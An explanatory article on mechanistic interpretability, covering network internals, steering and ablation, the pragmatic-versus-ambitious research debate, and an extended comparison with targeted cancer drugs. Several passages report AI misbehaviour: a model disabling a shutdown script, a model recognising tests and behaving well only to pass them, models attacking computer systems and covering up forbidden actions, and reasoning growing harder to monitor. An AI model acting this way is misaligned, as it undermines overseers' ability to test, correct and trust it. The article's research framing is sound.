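# Mechanistic interpretability of neural networks as a route to precise intervention in AI behaviour

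## What a neural network is and where its behaviour can be changed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognisers and most other current AI systems, but the people who build them cannot explain in any detail how they work. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Many researchers hope that a better understanding would let developers correct unwanted behaviour at its source, much as knowing the cause of a disease has sometimes let drug makers target that cause.

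### Weights, neurons and activations

A neural network is a long calculation that passes numbers representing a text or a picture through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting number is the neuron's activation, which serves as an input to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next.

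Take a toy network that scores how suspicious an email looks. It has two inputs (the number of exclamation marks and the number of links), two neurons, A and B, and one output. Neuron A has the weights 2 and −1, neuron B has −1 and 4, and the output adds A to twice B. For an email with three exclamation marks and one link:

- A = ReLU(2×3 − 1×1) = 5
- B = ReLU(−1×3 + 4×1) = 1
- output = 1×5 + 2×1 = 7

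Reading A's activation means recording its value, 5. If someone reruns the calculation with A held at zero, the output falls from 7 to 2, so A accounted for five of the seven points. Researchers call this ablation, which means removing a part's contribution to see what difference it made.

For an email with one exclamation mark and two links, A is 0, B is 7 and the output is 14. Ablating A changes nothing for this email, because A is already 0. The same part can matter a great deal for one input and not at all for another, so any claim about what a part does must specify the inputs it covers.

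Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary replacement. In a large network, a component may almost never take that value, so researchers often substitute the component's average instead, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A's average over the two emails is 2.5. Fixing A at that value gives scores of 4.5 and 16.5, so this version of ablation changes the second email's score, which setting A to zero did not.

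### How training sets the weights

A person picked the six weights above by hand. A large language model has billions of weights, sometimes trillions, and nobody knows how to choose good values in advance. Developers therefore use a procedure to set them, which Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) outlines. The weights start out random. The model receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Developers choose the data, the objective, the layout of the network and the algorithm, but they don't write any of the steps the finished model uses to predict a word. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes the same distinction between the rules of training, which the company designs, and the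 behaviours that emerge from them.

Training a neural network produces no source code that people can read. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah (2023) points out that a programmer turns a goal into source code, which is then compiled into the binary that the machine runs, while training goes straight from the goal to the binary. Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had worked out the comparison in an earlier note, where the weights correspond to the compiled program and the activations to the contents of its memory while it runs. Anyone who has the file can print every weight and record every activation, which Quanta Magazine remarks is data any neuroscientist would envy, but these numbers alone are not an explanation of how the network works.

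The analogy assumes that a network contains something like readable source code that can be recovered, which is an open question. Even if it does, Olah expects the work to be very hard, and guesses that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system.

### The transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

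Much of the field's picture of what happens next comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token's vector passes up through the layers, and every layer adds its own output to it. The running total is the residual stream. A layer has two parts, an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), so that for a model with L layers, leaving out a rescaling step:

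final vector = starting vector + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

The model then converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 of these layers.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, which are the only components that carry information from one token to another. Each head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token up to that point. The better a token's key matches the query, the more attention weight that token gets. The head also computes a vector called a value for each of these tokens, mixes the values in proportion to the attention weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Separate sets of parameters determine which tokens a head draws on and what it copies from them, so a researcher can study these one at a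 time.

The MLP processes each token's vector separately. Its neurons resemble those of the email scorer, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Barez and colleagues say that, roughly, attention mostly routes and combines information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

Transformers are convenient to study because the residual stream is a sum. A researcher can subtract the term that one head contributed and let the rest of the model run. But the later layers then receive a different input and produce different outputs, so removing an early term can change the total by much more or less than the term itself. The neurons also have to share the stream's limited dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons in the earlier layers outnumber those dimensions a hundred to one.

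### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image recogniser InceptionV1 that respond to curves, wheels and the heads of dogs. Often, though, a feature seems to lie along a direction, meaning a vector in the space of activations. The email scorer's activations on the first email form the vector (5, 1). Multiplying this vector entry by entry with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and adding the results gives the activation along that direction, 0.6×5 + 0.8×1 = 3.8. The direction (1, 0) corresponds to neuron A alone and gives its activation, 5. One proposed explanation for why features often don't correspond to single neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.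 Researchers try to separate the overlapping features with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah criticises the obvious candidates. Defining a feature as a property that people can put into words excludes anything a network represents that people do not understand. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of some concept and, more importantly for intervention, that changing it affect the behaviour that goes with that concept.

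A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. OpenAI gives a small example from a model trained on Python code, where a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn the opening mark into two signals, one indicating that it is a quotation mark and the other indicating which kind. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. This circuit still did the task when the researchers removed everything else, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. The researchers had made the circuit easier to isolate by forcing most of the model's weights to zero during training, and the model is far smaller than the leading commercial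 ones.

Researchers find and test such parts with a handful of tools. A probe is a small classifier that they train to read a property from a model's activations, for instance whether a word is a noun. A successful probe establishes that the information is present, which leaves open whether the network makes any use of it. Ablation and steering go further because they interfere with the computation. Steering means adding or removing a direction in the activations while the model runs. (Another standard tool, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another.)

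### Four places to intervene

A developer who wants a model to behave differently can act on the prompt, the activations, the weights or the training signal.

| Place | What the developer changes | How long it lasts | Knowledge of the internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text that the model receives, including standing instructions | While the text is there | Not needed |
| Activations | Numbers inside the model as it runs, for example by steering | While someone keeps applying the change | Needed: which component or direction, and at which layer |
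| Weights | Chosen weights, by calculation | Until someone changes them again | Needed: which weights, and what to change them to |
| Training signal | The examples or scores from which training works out its nudges | Until further training undoes it | Not needed, though a developer can use it |

The email scorer shows how the second and third rows differ. Holding A at zero while the network processes an email lowers that email's score by five points and does not affect the next one. Changing the weight between A and the output from 1 to 0 lowers the score by the same amount and also removes A's influence on every later email.

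Changing the training signal also alters the weights, but indirectly. The developer supplies examples of good answers, or scores for the model's own answers, and the training algorithm adjusts whichever weights improve the result. Ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, works this way. Fine-tuning and prompting are both unguided methods, meaning that they require no knowledge of the model's internals. Developers already rely on them, so an intervention based on such knowledge is worth the trouble only if it works better.

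Access to a network's internals doesn't by itself tell a researcher how they work. Quanta Magazine likens editing weights to brain surgery with a scalpel that can adjust single neurons, but that precision is little help to a researcher who doesn't know which of several billion places to edit. Some interventions need less knowledge than others. A researcher can find a direction for steering by comparing activations on two sets of prompts, without understanding the circuit that uses it, and Barez and colleagues describe a part of the field that pursues steering and monitoring without waiting for complete understanding. A developer can also use the internals during training, for example by making a probe's reading part of the score.

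### Where the name came from

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah. The term first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published from March 2020 to April 2021. The first article, *Zoom In*, describes Olah's early attempts to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

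Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which then dominated interpretability research on images. A saliency method scores each part of the input by how strongly the output would respond to a small change in it, and typically presents the scores as a heat map over the image. For the first email above, it gives links a score of 7 and exclamation marks a score of 0, because one more exclamation mark raises A by 2 and lowers B by 1, which leaves the output at 7. A reader could not learn from these scores that both neurons depend on exclamation marks and that their effects on the output cancel.

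Saliency methods also describe a network only in the neighbourhood of one input, as Olah notes. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction, and that some barely respond to changes in the model's weights. A claim about a circuit differs because it implies a prediction about what will happen if someone edits the weights, and that prediction can turn out wrong. For example, Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other over several layers before later neurons combine them.

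Olah and others brought the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Anthropic and to work on language models, where Elhage and colleagues first defined the field explicitly, as an attempt to reverse engineer the computations of transformers. By then, researchers in language processing had been probing and ablating networks for years, and some complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. The term has since come to be used more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses, from a strict one that requires a claim about causes inside the network to one that covers all research on interpreting AI models. Barez and colleagues stay close to the strict use, asking that a mechanistic analysis examine the network's internals and support its causal claims by intervening on them. A probe alone does not meet that standard, but it can if a researcher then changes the activations along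 the direction it found and checks whether the behaviour changes as expected.

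## What researchers want from mechanistic understanding

How much of a network someone needs to understand depends on what they want the knowledge for. Researchers give at least six reasons for studying a model's internals, and it is easy to mistake success at one for progress on another. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, praising weak essays and abandoning correct answers as soon as someone objects. Its developers could ask six different questions about this fault:

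| Aim | Question about the flattering model | How complete the understanding must be |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Is it flattering this user now? | A signal that reliably accompanies flattery |
| Intervention | What can we change to make it stop? | One place where a change works, and what else that change affects |
| Finding the cause of a known fault | Why did it praise this essay? | The factor that made the difference in this case |
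| Scientific explanation | How does the network produce flattery? | The whole mechanism, for the inputs that the explanation claims to cover |
| Predicting how training will generalise | Will training on these ratings make it flatter more? | How training changes the relevant parts, at least roughly |
| Assurance that a fault is absent | Can we rule out flattery altogether? | Everything that could produce flattery, on any input |

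### Detecting, repairing and explaining flattery

Monitoring requires the least mechanistic understanding. Developers can use a probe that detects flattery from a model's activations without knowing why it works, as long as it keeps working on conversations with real users. Reliable detection can still be hard to achieve. If 100 of 10,000 answers are flattering, and a probe catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the honest answers, 495 of its 585 alarms are false.

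Developers may be able to detect a behaviour very accurately and still not know how to fix it. A model might have two activations, u and v, which are both 1 when the user has voiced an opinion and 0 otherwise. The later layers use only v, and the model's tendency to agree with the user is 1 + 3v. A probe that reads u predicts this tendency perfectly. But if the developers set u to zero, the tendency stays at 4 for a user who has voiced an opinion, because v is still 1. They would have to find v, and they couldn't tell from the probe's accuracy that u was the wrong activation.

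A prompt asking for candour, or fine-tuning on frank criticism, might also stop the flattery without anyone learning what caused it. Researchers can change a model's internals with almost as little understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions) had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The team only needed a direction that worked, and did not have to know how the model recognises a test. The steering only partly suppressed the awareness,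 so 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves when it believes a situation is real.

Researchers can sometimes find the cause of a known fault without access to the model's internals. Nanda and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two incompatible instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation there.

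That diagnosis is satisfactory for most purposes, but it is not a mechanistic explanation, because it does not show how the network weighs one instruction against another. Similarly, the flattering chatbot's developers could delete the sentence in which a user mentions having spent a year on an essay, see the praise disappear, and conclude that the sentence caused it. To explain the flattery scientifically, they would also have to identify the components that turn such a sentence into praise. A network may have several routes to flattery, such as one triggered by stated opinions and another by signs of distress, so a correct account of one could leave much of the behaviour unexplained.

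Predicting how training will generalise is a different task, since it concerns a model that does not exist yet. If users give high ratings to answers that are both clear and agreeable, a model trained on those ratings could learn to be clear, to agree, or to do both. To predict which, developers need to know how training changes the model's parts, and a diagram of the current model's flattery circuit does not show this. A rough prediction may be enough if they only have to choose between two sets of training data.

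### Why assurance is the hardest aim

If 3,000 test conversations contain no flattery, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. The rule assumes that later conversations resemble the tested ones and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The second assumption did not hold for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Looking inside the model could in principle reveal behaviour that tests miss. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the goal as something like a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

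Showing that a model lacks a fault takes far more knowledge than showing that it has one. Researchers can establish that a model can flatter by finding one working circuit, but to establish that it can't, they would have to rule out every circuit that might produce flattery, including combinations of parts that look harmless individually. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised this worry in October 2026 about new evidence that most neurons in a language model have one main meaning. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Nanda doubts anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The number of possible combinations is an obstacle,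 since even 1,000 neurons form almost half a million pairs.

### The pragmatic case

A complete explanation of a network would serve most of these aims at once, and finding one is the goal of the ambitious programme in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in the pragmatic programme start from a particular safety problem, try to solve it and measure the result. Barez and colleagues list both programmes among six orientations in the field. For several years the large laboratories favoured the ambitious programme. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) presented Anthropic's research on superposition as the foundation for much larger goals, which would come within reach once researchers had solved superposition.

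Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced on December 1, 2025 that it had moved away from this programme. Earlier that year, Nanda had told Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. In the announcement, Nanda and colleagues say near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach, but partial understanding has already proved useful for safety. They also think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, may arrive fairly soon, which leaves little time for research that is useful only once it is complete.

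Another reason was that the team had found it easy to fool itself. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations for a given degree of sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could tell how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. The researchers say they learned far more from trying the method on practical tasks. The results were often poor, so they gave the method lower priority.

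Nanda and colleagues now recommend that researchers choose a "North Star", a goal that matters for making AGI go well, and then a proxy task, an objective test on today's models where success is evidence of progress towards that goal. The task can be a test of understanding. In one experiment they cite, Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. Nanda and colleagues also advise trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and probes, and setting a time limit on open-ended exploration. They aim to learn within two weeks whether a research direction is working.

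The Sonnet 4.5 case was a large part of the argument. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change, Nanda (2025) points out that simple steering worked better there than more complex methods. But some of the team's other successes are little evidence of the value of knowing a model's mechanisms. The Gemini investigation used only prompts and the model's written reasoning, neither of which requires looking at activations. Asked whether their approach is really mechanistic interpretability, Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is something broader and say that the label is unimportant.

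They also concede that the ambitious goals might succeed with more time and investment, and they do not want that research to stop. They accept that undirected basic science may produce the most important breakthroughs and think some of the field should pursue it, though they disagree among themselves about how much. Their claim is that the next researcher deciding what to work on should probably choose a pragmatic project. They also warn that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, would do well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically.

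### The ambitious case

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving a personal opinion, defends the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao first argues that researchers who understand a model's mechanism can distinguish between hypotheses that they could not tell apart from behaviour alone, for instance about whether the model is scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). Gao compares this to debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values and try to guess what went wrong, or use a debugger to watch the program run, which often exposes several false assumptions at once.

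The second argument is about future systems. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. If the developers of the flattering chatbot fixed it by trial and error, they would have little idea whether the same fix would work on its successor. If they knew why it worked, they could check whether the new model still met the conditions the fix depends on. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, think that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, and that studying the best current models closely is a sensible strategy even if this forecast is wrong. Much of the dispute depends on how closely future systems will resemble current ones, which no experiment on present models can settle.

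The two sides agree that measurement is needed. Gao thinks the ambitious programme has good measures of its own, such as whether a proposed circuit still reproduces the model's behaviour when researchers disable everything else. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these measures, so researchers use weaker versions and tighten them as the techniques improve.

Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison between two circuits. In 2022 Wang and colleagues explained how a small language model chooses which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLPs. With the sparse models described in the previous section, Gao's team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test is also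 somewhat stricter, because they replace activations outside the circuit with their averages over the model's general training text. Averages over examples of the task can still carry information about it.

Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the newer circuits come from models trained to be easy to interpret and the older one came from an ordinary model. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to understand than those in the published circuits. Gao accepts that the method itself cannot scale to the most advanced models. The hope is that researchers would learn from a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. Gao allows that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible.

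One reader who replied to the post doubted that the goal makes sense. The reader argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that certainty about even a single question would require proof that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. A good but fallible argument would be easier to obtain, but even that is hard in practice because of self-repair, where other parts of a network tend to compensate for a part that someone has removed. The reader added that a researcher who settles for fallible arguments is already close to the pragmatic position, but still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue because they seem more likely to carry over to very different AI systems.

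Another reply argued that the pragmatic approach has a limit. When developers use a signal from a model's internals to improve the model, they create pressure for the fault to persist in a form that the signal misses. Developers who kept only the versions of the chatbot that never set off their flattery probe might end up with one that flatters undetected. A deeper understanding could help them notice the flattery and correct its cause, which is a reason to want the ambitious programme to succeed but not evidence that it will.

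The new evidence on neurons from Nick Cammarata at the AI company Goodfire gave the ambitious side some encouragement in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collects the reactions in *I Can See Everything*. An OpenAI employee predicted that people may remember the work as a major moment in scientific history, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, reportedly thought it was merely fine. Mowshowitz considers it an important advance but does not expect it to solve interpretability soon.

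### Anthropic and Goodfire

Anthropic, where much of the ambitious programme had taken shape, announced its own change in priorities on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

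The reasons correspond closely to three of the six aims, the first of which is monitoring. Developers now rely heavily on reading what a model writes while it reasons, and Lindsey expects this to become less informative as models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, reading the written reasoning, which solved the Gemini case with so little effort, will work less often, and activations will become more valuable as evidence.

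Anthropic also needs to find the causes of known faults. Its models and others have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing internally when it acted. The remaining aim is to predict how training will shape a model's later behaviour. None of these aims requires explaining the whole network. Developers who learn why a model misbehaved may still find it easiest to change the training data rather than the model's internals.

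Lindsey's team still does basic science, including research on model cognition at several levels of abstraction. It also works less strictly than DeepMind recommends. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey prefers to pursue interesting questions without a set direction and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. They consider the team unusually successful with this approach but doubt that most researchers could work the same way.

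Goodfire wants to use interpretability to design AI deliberately. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company proposes identifying what a model would learn from each training example and choosing which of those lessons the model keeps. It concedes that specifying complex behaviour this way is a distant goal, but argues that developers can make useful progress without a complete mechanistic understanding because current tools can already detect and shape broad traits such as helpfulness, verbosity and caution.

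## The comparison with targeted therapies in medicine

Medicine offers some support for the idea that partial understanding can be enough. Nobody can explain everything a human cell does, but drug makers used knowledge of one faulty protein to develop imatinib, which treats a cancer that used to kill most patients within ten years. Imatinib is the standard example of a targeted therapy, a treatment designed to act on a particular molecule that drives a disease. But other drugs based on equally plausible explanations have failed, and some have done serious harm.

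### Imatinib and chronic myeloid leukaemia

In chronic myeloid leukaemia (CML), the bone marrow produces too many of certain blood cells. *From fatal disease to functional cure* (Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers found the cause. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed that patients' cancer cells had an abnormally short chromosome 22. Janet Rowley showed in 1973 that chromosomes 9 and 22 had swapped pieces, and in the 1980s other researchers found that the swap fuses two genes, BCR and ABL. Nearly all patients had the fused gene, but many scientists suspected that it merely accompanied the disease. In 1990 separate laboratories settled the question by showing that mice developed leukaemia when the fused gene was their only cancer-causing abnormality.

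The gene codes for the protein BCR-ABL, a tyrosine kinase. Kinases are enzymes that regulate other proteins by attaching phosphate groups taken from a molecule called ATP. Healthy cells switch their kinases on and off, but BCR-ABL is always active, so it keeps stimulating several signalling pathways that make cells multiply and keep them alive. The leukaemic cells depend on it to survive. Imatinib sits in the pocket where ATP would otherwise bind, so BCR-ABL has no phosphate to attach.

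A team at the drug company Ciba-Geigy (now Novartis), working with the oncologist Brian Druker, developed imatinib from a compound found in a screen for inhibitors of a different kinase. The chemists assessed hundreds of new compounds to find ones that fitted BCR-ABL better. Sceptics doubted that a drug could single out one or a few of the 90 human tyrosine kinases, or that blocking a single kinase would be enough to treat cancer. Imatinib isn't perfectly selective, since it also blocks normal ABL and two other kinases, KIT and PDGFR. But in laboratory tests it killed cells with BCR-ABL and spared the cells they were derived from, which lacked it. In the first clinical trial, which began in 1998, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who received at least 300 mg a day.

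*Long-Term Outcomes of Imatinib Treatment for Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* (Hochhaus, Larson and colleagues, 2017) reports the final results of IRIS, a much larger trial. Researchers randomly assigned 1,106 newly diagnosed patients to imatinib or to interferon alfa, an immune-system protein, combined with the chemotherapy drug cytarabine. After 18 months, doctors found no cells with the short chromosome in an estimated 76.2% of the imatinib group and 14.5% of the other group. An estimated 83.3% of the imatinib group were alive after ten years.

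Older chemotherapy drugs for CML, such as busulfan and hydroxyurea, act on dividing cells in general. They controlled blood counts but did not stop the disease from advancing, and only about 10–20% of patients survived for ten years. Interferon alfa, the main treatment from the 1980s, improved survival only marginally. Ten-year survival with imatinib was 83.3%, but these patients were treated in a later period, so other improvements in care may account for some of the difference. The comparison within IRIS is no cleaner, because almost two thirds of the comparison group switched to imatinib, typically within a year, and that group's ten-year survival was 78.8%. The investigators also lost track of 111 of the 553 patients in the imatinib group. If all 111 had died, survival would have been 64.4%, still several times the historical rate.

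Imatinib was also easier to tolerate. Of the patients assigned to it, 6.9% stopped because of adverse events, whereas 26.2% of the comparison group switched treatment because of unacceptable side effects. But imatinib blocks the protein made by the fused gene and doesn't remove the gene itself, so most patients have to keep taking it. About half of those who respond well enough to try stopping remain in remission.

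### The mapping and the argument

The comparison between targeted drugs and interventions on neural networks has no standard statement, but several writers have drawn on medicine in other ways. Amodei's image of a highly accurate MRI scan concerns diagnosis rather than treatment. Thomas Dooms, an interpretability researcher who disclaims any knowledge of medicine, comes closer to treatment in *Neural networks and the human body*. Dooms likens much existing research on networks to humourism, the ancient theory that illness comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids. Doctors who believed it bled their patients, often harmfully, and the theory lasted because it sounded reasonable and people did not test it properly. Dooms hopes that researchers who can reason about causes inside a network will be able to locate the parts responsible for, say, racism and cut them out, instead of trying to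 clean the training data. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a philosophical paper, recommends that AI researchers adopt the strategies life scientists use to discover how a system's parts are organised.

With targeted drugs, the terms pair up like this:

| Medicine | Neural network | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Unwanted behaviour | Doctors can confirm CML with a genetic test, while people may disagree about which answers are flattery |
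| Molecular target | Feature or circuit | A protein is a physical object, while a feature depends partly on the method that found it |
| Drug | Steering or a weight edit | Imatinib is more like steering, because it works only while someone applies it; an edit is more like repairing the gene |
| Chemotherapy | Broad retraining | Both act widely, but retraining usually does much less damage |
| Side effects | Lost abilities | Both may show up only in tests that nobody thought to run |
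| Resistance | Self-repair, or relearning in later training | Tumours evolve during treatment, while a finished model's weights stay fixed |

The comparison supports an argument with five premises:

1. The behaviour has parts that people can describe.
2. Researchers can tell the responsible parts from those that merely correlate with the behaviour.
3. Knowing the responsible parts shows where to act.
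4. Acting there changes the behaviour, changes little else, and keeps working.
5. The result is better than what developers could get without the knowledge.

If all five conditions hold for some behaviour, studying its mechanism is a good way to correct it. They all held for CML. Researchers could describe the gene, its protein and the signals the protein sets off. The mouse experiments showed that the gene could cause the disease, and the ATP pocket gave chemists a target for a drug. Most patients then did well for a decade with tolerable side effects, far better than patients had done on the older drugs.

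The conclusion doesn't follow if any one premise fails. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding for a given behaviour, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. CML was also a favourable case, because a single abnormality can cause the disease and the cancer cells need it to survive. AI behaviours may have several causes, so medicine's harder cases are a better guide to how often interpretability will allow precise intervention.

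### Correct causes and disappointing treatments

Doctors often know the cause of a disease but have no treatment for it. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, reports that geneticists can detect disease-causing mutations in more than 8,000 human genes, but fewer than 5% of the known mutations have a treatment. Greka's team studied a family with inherited kidney failure caused by a single wrong letter in the DNA, which made cells produce a malformed protein that built up and killed them. The team took more than five years to find a way to intervene, through a different molecule, a receptor that held the toxic protein inside the cell. A drug candidate that makes the receptor release the protein for disposal has worked in human cells and mice and is moving towards clinical trials.

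For that family, the second premise held years before the third did. Networks may pose the same difficulty. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers can sometimes change what a model knows about something by altering a part other than the one that seems to store it.

A treatment can also stop working after it has succeeded. Some patients who relapsed on imatinib had new mutations in BCR-ABL that made it harder for the drug to bind. Hochhaus and colleagues describe the first one identified, T315I, which confers very strong resistance, and say that researchers soon found more than 100 others. In IRIS, 15.9% of the patients assigned to imatinib stopped taking it because it was not working well enough, though mutations were not the only possible reason.

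Knowing the mechanism also helped researchers address resistance, because they could see why imatinib no longer bound and what a replacement would have to do. The later drug dasatinib is 300 times as potent as imatinib and works against most of the mutations, though not T315I. Chemists then used the protein's structure to design ponatinib specifically against T315I. As first treatments, the more potent second-generation drugs produce fast and deep responses in more patients than imatinib does, but patients do not live longer overall.

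BRAF inhibitors are a harder case for the argument, because they often shrink tumours in one cancer but rarely in another with the same mutation. BRAF is a protein that relays growth signals, and the V600E mutation leaves it permanently active. The drug vemurafenib blocks the mutated form. In a mid-stage trial in melanoma, a skin cancer, it shrank tumours in 53% of patients, according to *BRAF Mutation in Colorectal Cancers*. Kopetz, Desai and colleagues (2015), in *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib*, gave the drug to 21 people with colorectal cancer and the same mutation. Only one responded, and the disease typically progressed after 2.1 months.

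The drug had reached similar blood concentrations in these patients as in melanoma patients. Experiments on mice also suggested that the mutation helps to start colorectal cancer, so it was probably not a mere correlate. Five of the 21 patients developed new squamous-cell skin cancers as a side effect of the treatment, a known risk of BRAF inhibitors.

Prahallad, Sun and colleagues (2012) reported an explanation in *Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR*. They silenced kinase genes in human cells to see which loss would make vemurafenib more effective, and identified EGFR, a receptor that also stimulates growth. Blocking BRAF in colon cancer cells rapidly activates EGFR, so the cells keep multiplying. Melanoma cells have very little EGFR, and they became resistant to the drug when the researchers added it. *Targeting BRAF and RAS in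 Colorectal Cancer* describes another experiment on colorectal cancer cells, in which the growth signal had recovered within 24 hours of treatment.

This explanation suggested blocking both proteins. *Encorafenib, Cetuximab, and mFOLFOX6 in BRAF-Mutated Colorectal Cancer* (2025) reports a trial in which patients who received a BRAF inhibitor, an EGFR inhibitor and chemotherapy survived for a median of 30.3 months, compared with 15.1 months for patients on standard care, which was also based on chemotherapy. An accurate account of one component was therefore a poor guide to the effect of blocking it, but a somewhat fuller account led to a treatment that doubled median survival. That treatment still included chemotherapy, and 46.1% of patients on the combination had serious adverse events, compared with 38.9% on standard care.

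Self-repair could defeat an intervention on a network in a similar way. The other main route to resistance is selection. Kopetz and colleagues implanted a colorectal tumour in mice and treated it with a close relative of vemurafenib. Before treatment, fewer than one in a thousand copies of the KRAS gene carried a particular mutation. The tumour shrank, then grew back within eight weeks, by which time more than 40% of the copies carried the mutation, because cells with it had survived and multiplied. Nothing inside a network competes in this way while its weights are fixed, but further training can favour whatever restores the old behaviour. A developer who edits a model and then resumes training therefore has more reason to worry about resistance than one who doesn't train it further.

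### Treatments based on wrong explanations

Heart attack survivors who have many extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are at higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they also save lives. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats had subsided to continue with a drug or take a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

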